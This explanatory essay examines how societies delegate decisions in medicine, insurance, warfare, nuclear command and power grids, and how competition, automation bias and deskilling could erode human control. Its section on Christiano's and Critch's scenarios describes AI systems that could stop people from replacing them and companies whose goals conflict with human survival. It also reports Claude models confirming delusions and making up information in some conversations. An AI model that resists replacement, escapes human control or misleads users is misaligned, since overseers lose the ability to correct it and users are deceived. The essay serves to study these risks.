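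The families put the program's error rate at 90% because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. That figure is weak evidence, since only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had the strongest cases. Reversals were also common across the industry. The US health department's inspector general found that, across all kinds of care, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of their own denials that were appealed between 2014 and 2016.

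A Senate subcommittee published better evidence of change in 2024. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review. The timing fits the drift claim, but telling human reviewers to be stricter could also have doubled the refusal rate. Even before the automation, the insurer's reviewers decided whether to pay, using written criteria, and the patient's own doctor could only object.

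### Target lists in war

The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2023 and 2024 on two systems that Israeli forces used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to strike. Lavender reportedly uses surveillance data to rate nearly every resident from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Six intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew that roughly one in ten marks was wrong. At those rates, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and roughly 3,700 of them would be mistakes.

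The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. They say they do not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They also say analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Bernardi and colleagues treat the reports of high civilian casualties as allegations.

Both sides agree that a person approves each strike, but they disagree about whether that approval amounts to a decision. The best evidence would be how often analysts reject a name. The army has not published that rate, and the magazine relied on testimony from people who had seen only part of the operation.

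Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a computer system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. If so, analysts had far more targets to check, and each one got less attention unless the army hired many more analysts. Armies handed part of this work to computers long ago. In the Vietnam War, American sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail sent signals to computers in Thailand, which estimated where trucks would be, and aircraft bombed those places. Earlier still, armies targeted whole cities, so a list of named individuals may involve more human judgment about whom to attack than the practice it replaced.

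In 2026, the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models in the future. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involvement, arguing that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department said it had no plans for either use but would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

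On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute showed that one limit on delegation was fragile, because it was a term in a contract and the department could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. The dispute is not evidence that Claude has ever chosen a target and fired.

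### Nuclear warning and launch

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites that watched for the heat of missile engines reported a launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether it was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

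Petrov's story is a popular example of a human overruling a machine, but he controlled only the advice that Soviet leaders received. They would have decided whether to fire missiles, and they might have doubted the warning too. Petrov could reject the computer's warning because he had other grounds for judging it, which an officer with only the screen to go on would have lacked.

False warnings were also common on the American side. A 1980 Senate report counted about 150 over eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. People dismissed every one. That is a good record for human review, but it does not show how the same people would have handled a real attack.

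The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Accounts by former Soviet officials describe it as semi-automatic:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the military command.
4. If there have been explosions and the command is silent, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
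5. If those officers decide to launch, rockets fly across the country and transmit the order to the remaining missiles.

Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and, by these accounts, rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real, whereas without Perimeter he might feel he had to fire before the missiles landed. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but nobody outside the Russian military can verify how it works now or how often it has failed in tests.

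Very few people have ever controlled the use of these weapons. In the United States the president alone can order it, perhaps with only minutes to decide, and a missile crew that receives a valid order has to carry it out. Keeping a human in charge therefore means protecting the judgment of those few people.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it neither provides for inspections nor defines human control. Biden left office two months later, so its force depends on what Xi and later American presidents choose to do. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, whereas in 2022 the United States, Britain and France had also promised to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing that decision. Under the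 narrower wording, a president could decide alone based on a warning that no person had checked.

### Electricity grids

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London. Within two minutes, a gas power station and an offshore wind farm lost most of their output, and many small generators shut down. The grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles per second, fell to 48.8. At that level, automatic switches cut off about a million customers, including Newcastle airport, to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing. Power was back within about 45 minutes.

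These switches can only measure frequency and disconnect power, and nobody can override them in time. The energy regulator, Ofgem, found that they had cut off some small generators along with the customers, which reduced the benefit of the disconnection.

This is the most extreme case of delegation, since the switches act without review. But people keep a great deal of control, because engineers choose in advance the grid frequency that triggers the switches and which districts lose power first, and they can change both after studying each failure. Human control has not declined here either, because no operator was ever quick enough to disconnect districts by hand. American utilities widely adopted automatic disconnection, using electromechanical relays, after the north-eastern blackout of 1965.

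American stock exchanges stop all trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. This gives people time to think. A power grid can't be paused in this way because supply and demand have to match from second to second. Engineers must therefore do their thinking beforehand.

### How much of this shows a trend

The evidence over time differs greatly between the cases:

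| Decision | Who or what decided before | Evidence over time |
|---|---|---|
| Donor livers in the UK | Transplant centres, with a severity formula | Yearly figures from 2017 to 2025, including refusals |
| Nursing care for insured Americans | Insurers' reviewers, with written criteria | Refusals of care from 2020 to 2022, but no count of how often staff overrode the program |
| Targets in Gaza | Intelligence officers | One general's comparison, and otherwise testimony |
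| Nuclear warning and launch | A few leaders and officers, under fixed procedures | American false alarms for some years, and single incidents elsewhere |
| Grid disconnection | Electromechanical relays | Investigations of individual blackouts |

Only the liver figures track both the algorithm's share of decisions and what people did with its output. They show that doctors' control fell sharply in 2018 and has partly recovered since. This fits poorly with a steady drift away from human control, but one scheme in one country can't represent all of medicine, let alone war.

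The other cases also come from a biased sample. Journalists and courts look into an algorithm when someone has suffered or complained, so the public hears little about systems that people routinely overrule, or about unchecked systems that have not yet failed visibly. Adding more scandals would not correct this bias. A researcher would need to pick hospitals, insurers or army units without knowing how their software had performed, then count how often people changed its recommendations.

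## How separate, sensible acts of delegation add up to dependence

Arthur's model does not explain why the first hospitals would hand their decisions to software. The usual explanation is competition. An organisation that delegates a decision saves time or money, and its rivals must then delegate too or fall behind. Eventually they all rely on software, although none intended to and each made the best choice available at the time.

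### The competitive argument step by step

Suppose ten firms supply a country's supermarkets with food. Each employs planners who decide every evening what to buy and where to send it, which in a bad harvest means deciding who eats. The argument then has four steps:

1. One firm lets software place its orders. The software buys within a minute of a price change, so the firm gets the cheapest grain.
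2. The other nine firms lose customers until they do the same.
3. With ten programs trading, prices change every few minutes. A planner who takes ten minutes to review an order is now approving one that is out of date.
4. The firms buy more software to watch the first programs and to predict what their rivals' programs will do.

If a food company's software places 4,800 orders a day and a planner can review 48 in an eight-hour shift, the company would need a hundred planners to review every order. It could hire them, but its food would then cost more than its competitors'.

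In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describe people losing control to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone seizing power. They call the last step self-reinforcing dependence, in which firms need more AI to keep up once AI sets the pace of business. They expect AI to start with emails and office administration and to end up running supply chains too large for any person to manage. By then people would have lost the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Governments would be in the same position, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it.

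Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to a power grid, which no country can shut down without immense harm. Like Kaczynski's argument, this comparison does not rule out a gradual phase-out. But a firm that phases out its software alone loses customers throughout, so even a gradual phase-out requires its rivals to do the same. Kaczynski did not have this argument from competition.

How strongly competition pushes firms to delegate depends on what human review costs. Suppose a careful firm grows by 9.5% a year and its rivals by 10%. After fifty years it will still be about 80% as large as a rival that started at the same size. If review cuts its growth to 5%, it will be about a tenth as large. The firm could be called "outpaced" in both cases. The argument therefore holds only if review is expensive, or if profit margins are so thin that even a small expense would put a firm out of business.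 That may be true of grain trading but is less obviously true of surgery.

### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

Two earlier accounts describe where this process might lead. The first is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), by Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A program can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and counting votes, but it can't learn in this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal, so that companies, police forces and legislatures get better at whatever they can count. Whittlestone and Clarke's example of policing software that hides its failures comes from this essay.

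For a while people correct the problem by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so they delegate that job too. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and he doubts there would ever be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the work it will do quite well, and that AI is likely to take over the job of understanding it too.

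Christiano also explained why he thinks people could not reverse delegation on this scale. He asked listeners of the podcast AXRP (2021) to imagine handing the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to replace them. The competitive argument supports at most the first of these obstacles, which would exist even if every system were perfectly obedient. The second depends on what the systems are trying to do, which evidence about markets cannot establish.

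Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put competition at the centre of his account in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can even be easier than persuading one member.

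Critch's main story is the "production web", a set of companies that automate their management and then trade mostly with one another. Governments cannot follow what the companies are doing. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. Courts offer little help, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Critch tells three versions of the story, all of which end in human extinction. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, and in the third the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed.

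The three versions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Critch wrote all of them to end the same way. Changing the order in which people lose their jobs does not test whether competition is strong enough to remove everyone. The ending also requires companies whose software pursues goals that conflict with human survival, but people could become dependent on software that has no such goals. Critch is right, though, that if competition drives the process, fixing or closing one company will not stop it. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safer.

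In another of his stories, two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to destroy the other if it detects one. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate if an attack appears. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported that a 1983 alert was false, could use his own judgment, but the people in Critch's story are not allowed to. A country can therefore keep a person at every step and still lose the benefit of human judgment if it decides in advance what that person must do.

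### How users stop checking

Angjelin Hila, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, has turned part of this argument into a model. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, starts with individuals, mostly users of chatbots, and then asks what happens when many of them make the same choice. The model has five strategies, and a planner at one of the food firms could use any of them with a program's forecast of demand:

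| Strategy | What the planner does with the forecast |
|---|---|
| Reflective augmentation | Looks for objections and uses the forecast only if she can justify it herself |
| Collaborative synthesis | Sets goals and limits, then revises the forecast with the program over several rounds |
| Supervisory verification | Lets the program make the forecast, then checks its facts and sources before using it |
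| Selective offloading | Accepts the forecast for biscuits but checks the one for infant formula |
| Instrumental delegation | Accepts every forecast by default, unless an error is obvious |

Three signals move people between strategies: how much they trust the program, how noticeable its errors are, and how much effort checking seems to take. Hila writes the rule as

next strategy = *f*(current strategy, signals, history, type of user).

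A planner might begin by checking every forecast. This takes her forty minutes a day, and after a month she has found no errors, so she checks only the forecasts for infant formula, and later she checks none. If a lorry then arrives full of the wrong food, she may start checking again.

The signals also affect one another. A planner who checks less finds fewer errors, so her trust grows even if the program gets worse. Hila adds that a confident, fluent answer earns trust whether or not it is correct, and that AI companies profit from use and so have a reason to encourage that trust. A planner who knows little about the subject has the most trouble checking the program's answers, so she is the easiest to mislead.

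Hila expects people to settle into different habits depending on what they want. People who want to understand a subject delegate more as their trust grows, then pull back when they find errors. Those who want to produce as much as possible come to accept answers by default. Cautious users keep checking whatever matters most. This is plausible, but Hila never specifies the function *f*. Without knowing how much extra effort outweighs a given level of distrust, nobody can calculate how many users will fall into each group, and almost any pattern of behaviour would fit the theory.

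### A change to Arthur's payoff

Hila keeps the gain from other users in Arthur's payoff, but replaces the fixed natural preference with the quality of the result divided by what it costs to produce:

*U* = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of what they get, *C* is the effort it takes them, and *r* is the gain from doing as others do. Delegating makes *C* small, so it looks attractive at first. The important change is that *P* depends on *n*. Hila argues that quality may rise at first but falls once so many people delegate that errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

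The paper contains no numbers, so the following ones are invented. A hundred planners each choose between delegating, which takes one hour, and checking, which takes two. Checked work always has a quality of 10. Delegated work also has a quality of 10 until forty planners delegate, and loses 0.1 with every planner after that, so it falls to 4 if all hundred do. The gain from matching others, *r*, is 0.02 per person. One planner's payoffs are then:

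| | She delegates | She checks |
|---|---|---|
| The other 99 check | 10 + 0.02 = 10.02 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| The other 99 delegate | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 0.02 = 5.02 |

She does better by delegating in both rows and for every number of delegating colleagues in between. So all hundred delegate and get 6 each, although they would have got 7 each if they had all checked.

The small gain from matching others, *r*, determines here whether anyone keeps checking. If *r* were zero, planners would go back to checking whenever delegated work fell below 5, which happens when more than ninety of them delegate. About ten would keep checking, and quality would fall no further. With *r* at 0.02, even those ten stop checking. Shared file formats, common deadlines and customers who expect an instant answer could all create such a gain. Anyone who wants people to keep checking might therefore achieve more by making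 it easy to work differently from everyone else than by warning them about errors.

A large gain from matching others has the opposite effect at the start. With *r* at 0.1, a planner surrounded by 99 colleagues who check would get 15 by checking and only 10.1 by delegating, so nobody would be the first to delegate. Hila's formula can therefore produce either outcome, and only measurement could show which applies to a given profession.

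Hila also borrows an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people often wait to act until enough others have. Suppose that one of the ten food firms will delegate on its own initiative, another once one firm has done so, another once two have, and so on. All ten end up delegating. But if the second firm waits for two others instead of one, the process stops after the first firm. A little reluctance early on could therefore lead two industries that look almost identical to very different outcomes.

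### Ten firms that skip their checks

Hila describes the central conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if no one does. The ten food firms can face the same dilemma. Suppose all ten use software, and each decides whether to pay people to check its output. A firm that skips the checks saves 3 units, but it also lets errors into the price and stock data that all ten share, which costs every firm, itself included, 0.5 units.

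| Number of other firms that skip | This firm's result if it checks | This firm's result if it skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 |

In every row, the firm gains 2.5 units by skipping the check, because it saves 3 units while the resulting loss of 5 is spread across all ten firms. But if all ten skip, each saves 3 and loses 5, so each ends up 2 units worse off than if all had checked. A manager could understand this and still skip, because her firm would do worse if she alone checked.

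The loss to each firm grows with the number of firms that skip. With six firms and the same costs, each would save 3 and lose 3 if they all skipped, so none would be worse off. With sixty, each would still save 3 but would lose 30. Shared errors are therefore a bigger problem when many organisations use the same data or program.

Sweden's switch to driving on the right is only a partial model for solving this. Coordinating the switch was enough there because drivers only need to match one another, and once everyone drove on the right, no driver had any reason to go back to the left. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If all ten began checking on the same day, each could gain 2.5 by stopping the next morning, so somebody would also have to enforce the agreement.

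### What changes the result

Liability would work if courts could trace the damage. When one firm skips checking, the other nine lose 4.5 units between them. If the firm had to pay for all of that, skipping would leave it 2 units worse off, so it would check. If the others can prove only half of their losses, the firm pays 2.25 units and still gains 0.25 by skipping. Checking becomes worthwhile only when the firm expects to pay for more than about 56% of the damage. When errors spread through shared data, a court may struggle to trace even that much, and in Critch's story the courts see no harm at all until it is too late.

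Making errors visible helps only if people can see who made them. If a newspaper reported that the whole food system was losing 50 units, each firm would still gain 2.5 by skipping. If supermarkets could see which firm had sent the wrong orders and took away 3 units of its business, the firm would no longer gain by skipping. Shared software makes this harder. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how similar AI systems can make the same mistake at once, with high confidence, so the failure looks like agreement. If all ten firms use the same forecasting program, comparing their forecasts would not reveal the program's errors.

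Talking does not change the payoffs in a single round, since a firm can promise to check and then skip. Promises can work if the firms deal with each other repeatedly. A firm that breaks its promise gains 2.5, but it loses 4 if the other nine find out and respond by skipping the next two rounds. Hila is more optimistic about talking than this calculation justifies, and draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to argue that people who discuss how to use AI take on obligations to one another. Merely noticing that colleagues delegate, by contrast, encourages people to copy them, according to Hila.

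Not every firm has to agree, however. If seven of the ten promise to check and keep their word, each gives up the 3 units it would have saved but avoids 3.5 units of damage, so it ends up slightly better off than if all ten had skipped. This holds even though the other three firms benefit without checking. A group of six would only break even.

Institutional standards rely on enforcement rather than trust. If an inspector examines one firm in five each year, a fine of more than 12.5 units makes skipping the checks cost a firm more than it saves, on average. The firms would be 20 units better off in total if they all checked, so inspections would be worth funding at a cost of up to 20 units. But the inspector would have to test whether the checks catch errors, because a firm could easily satisfy a rule that a person must approve every order by using someone who approves everything.

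Hila concludes that communication and institutional standards can move a group away from the bad outcome but are unlikely to eliminate people who benefit without contributing. The paper's remedies include audits and penalties, but not liability by name. Hila also expects organisations to develop better rules once the effects of mass delegation on productivity and quality become apparent. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, in which quality falls because nobody detects the errors, since institutions cannot react to damage that stays hidden.

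There may be no inspector to check whether countries keep their agreements with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development for this reason. They argue that without a way to verify compliance, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. A promise to keep people in control of military software would also be hard to verify, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer thought before approving a target.

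### Whether real behaviour fits, and whether competition punishes bad delegation

Hila's paper offers no data, and figures on how many firms use AI could not test its model. The model predicts rapid adoption, but firms would also adopt AI rapidly if the software were simply good. A proper test would measure how often people check or change the software's output. In an industry where firms adopted AI at different times, researchers could see whether a firm's staff check less after its rivals adopt AI, even though the firm's own software has not improved. A drop in checking would be evidence of competitive pressure, and a steady rate would be evidence against it.

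Britain's liver transplant scheme provides roughly the kind of data needed. Hospitals still decline nearly half of the livers that the program offers to patients with chronic disease, so they are far from accepting offers by default. But these hospitals do not win business from one another by accepting offers faster, and a surgeon who accepts a bad liver sees the result in her own patient. The scheme suggests that people keep checking when errors are visible and competition is weak, which is consistent with the model but does not test its main claim.

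The model fits the American insurer UnitedHealth less well. If STAT's reporting is right, the company's own rule put pressure on employees to accept the program's estimate, and that pressure would have worked even if every employee had wanted to check. Hila treats institutional standards as a remedy, but an institution can also require its staff to accept a program's output by default.

The competitive argument also tends to depend on delegation making a firm more successful. But a food firm whose software keeps sending bread to the wrong city will lose customers to one with better software or more human planners. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards, and that its effects are likely to differ between industries. Aviation is a plausible example, since crashes are public, investigators look for the cause, and passengers can choose another airline.

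Competition is much less effective against rare failures. Suppose that skipping checks saves a firm 3 units a year but creates a 4% annual chance of a failure that costs 100. The firm loses an average of 4 units a year to save 3, so skipping checks is against its own interest. Yet it has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without a failure. By then it would have saved 30 units, which it could have used to undercut careful rivals, perhaps driving them out of business before a failure showed that the checks were worthwhile.

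Customers also can't punish a company for errors that harm someone else or that they never discover. Very few of UnitedHealth's patients appealed, so most wrong refusals, however many there were, would never have been reversed. The problem is even harder for armies. Rivalry gives them strong reasons to delegate, but they may go decades without fighting an equally strong opponent, and a badly designed system can look like a success until they do.

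## How people lose the skill and attention needed to take decisions back

A hospital can take a decision back from its software only if its staff notice that the software is going wrong and can do the work without it. Automation bias makes them less likely to notice, and deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, leaves fewer people who could take over. Competition can encourage both, but they can also happen in a public hospital with no rivals.

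### When the software is wrong

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Beside each one they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

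| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in a clinic, because real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient's health depended on the readers' answers.

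Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it points to a weakness in any arrangement where people review only the cases that software flags, since they have no chance to overrule it on the rest.

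Training may not solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received advice from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The problem also occurs with human advice. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert, it misled physicians about equally.

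All these experiments tested individuals, so they do not show how much institutional rules would help. For example, an institution can have two people read the same case separately, or make a doctor record her own view before she sees the software's.

### Why a hospital might drop its reviewer

Suppose a hospital's bed-allocation software gets ten of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects three of those errors but also overrides 20 decisions that were right. The hospital now has 7 + 20 = 27 errors, compared with ten from the software alone. A manager who removes the reviewer cuts the measured errors by almost two-thirds and saves a salary.

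Real managers may soon face figures like these. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through six written cases. According to Sánchez, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Reducing human work can also be good for patients. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

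The hospital's error count weights all errors equally. If each error the reviewer catches would have killed someone, and each wrong override makes a patient wait an hour, the hospital should keep her. Leaving her salary aside, she is worth keeping in this example if the errors she catches are at least seven times as harmful as the ones she adds.

The count also holds only if the software keeps working as well as it does now. Suppose a new disease changes the mix of patances, and the software starts to get 100 cases in 1,000 wrong. If the reviewer still catches 30% of errors and overrides about 2% of correct decisions, the hospital has 88 errors with her and 100 without. She improves the results whenever the software gets more than about 63 cases wrong. Her overrides also rise from 23 to 48, which would be a sign that something had changed, even if the hospital couldn't yet tell which overrides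 were right. A hospital that dropped her while the software was working well would have neither the reduction in errors nor the warning.

Overrides can warn that a system is failing only if somebody counts them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had checked it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been seeing those alerts one patient at a time, and their involvement had not been enough to reveal the failure.

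Automation bias makes it more likely that a hospital will remove its reviewer. A reviewer who has come to trust the software catches fewer of its errors, so she looks less useful when the hospital assesses her work. The hospital could then reasonably conclude that she adds nothing, even though the software made her less attentive.

### What happened to endoscopists' skills

Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

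The decline is what one would expect if doctors had lost skill, but Sánchez points out that the season or the mix of patients could also explain it. For example, if the centres had begun using the AI for the patients most likely to have growths, doctors would have had fewer growths to find in the remaining patients. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they had not randomly assigned patients to the two kinds of examination.

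*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. Across 5,013 examinations, 13 endoscopists each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

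| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but they did not clearly keep the gain afterwards. Of the 13 endoscopists, six found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often, and two about as often.

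Both results may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for the experienced group is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists also did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase.

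The Norwegian result is encouraging for a hospital that wants to know whether it could switch its software off next year, but it is weaker evidence about a whole country over thirty years. Every endoscopist in the trial had done at least 100 examinations before it began, so they had a skill to return to. Doctors who use AI from their first day of training might never acquire that skill, and neither study included such doctors.

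### Reliance in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for a more personal kind of dependence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, a user who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend and sends each one unchanged would count as showing this potential, even if she is happy with the messages.

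Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In about one conversation in 5,600, the researchers found signs, such as regret at sending a message Claude wrote, that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. The true figure is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice.

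Another Claude model did the rating, and it was within one level of a human's rating in over 95% of test cases. But this is a lenient test, because the scale has only four levels. A program that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

The researchers also sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, even within the riskiest topics. A shift towards those topics therefore can't fully explain the rise, but who leaves ratings may also have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential, but less often to those in which they had acted and regretted it.

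The study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so it can't show that anyone lost a skill. It also covers private users rather than institutions such as a ministry or a hospital. Its most useful finding about institutions concerns AI companies, which train their models on human ratings and could end up rewarding dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the kind of scoring model Anthropic uses in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were.

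### How shared knowledge could run down

A country could retrain its doctors from textbooks only if the textbooks were still right. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, an MIT working paper without peer review, model how that kind of shared knowledge could disappear. They make four main assumptions:

- A good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful.
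- Someone who works through a case learns about it and also adds a little to what everyone knows.
- AI supplies knowledge of the case, so people have less reason to work through it themselves.
- General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one line:

next year's knowledge = (1 − *δ*) × this year's knowledge + *λ* × effort

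Here *δ* is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year, and *λ* is how much knowledge a unit of effort adds. People put in less effort as AI becomes more accurate.

In an invented example, a country has 80 units of medical knowledge. Each year a tenth of it goes out of date and learning adds 8 units, so the total stays at 80. But people bother to learn only if

knowledge × (1 − accuracy of the AI) > 20.

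Without AI, people keep learning as long as the country has more than 20 units of knowledge. With AI that is 50% accurate, the country needs more than 40. It has 80, so people keep learning and also get useful advice. With AI that is 80% accurate, it would need more than 100, so everyone stops learning and the country's knowledge shrinks by a tenth each year.

After seven years, about 38 units of knowledge are left. If the government now forces the AI's accuracy back down to 50%, nobody starts learning again, because with that version in use, people resume learning only when more than 40 units are left. Under a complete ban, people would resume learning and knowledge would pass 42 units within a year, and the government could then allow the 50% version again. After fourteen years, only 18 units are left and even a ban comes too late. In its summary of the paper, the MIT Stone Center describes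 the same policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

In the full model, people can also cut back on learning by degrees, and AI does the most good at some moderate level of accuracy. Beyond that level, the harm from lost knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. Nobody knows where that level lies. Kallel and El Louadi note that the paper does not estimate how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves, which the collapse depends on. In the example, if compulsory training added 3 units a year however good the AI was, knowledge would settle at 30 instead of vanishing. Better ways of pooling what people learn would also help, without making anyone's AI worse.

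The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may now do so in private chats and company documents. They may also use the time saved to solve harder problems and publish the answers, which would undermine the model.

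Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who learned before AI and could teach the young. The MIT Stone Center accepts that AI could itself add to general knowledge, but expects this to prevent erosion only if the effect is very strong.

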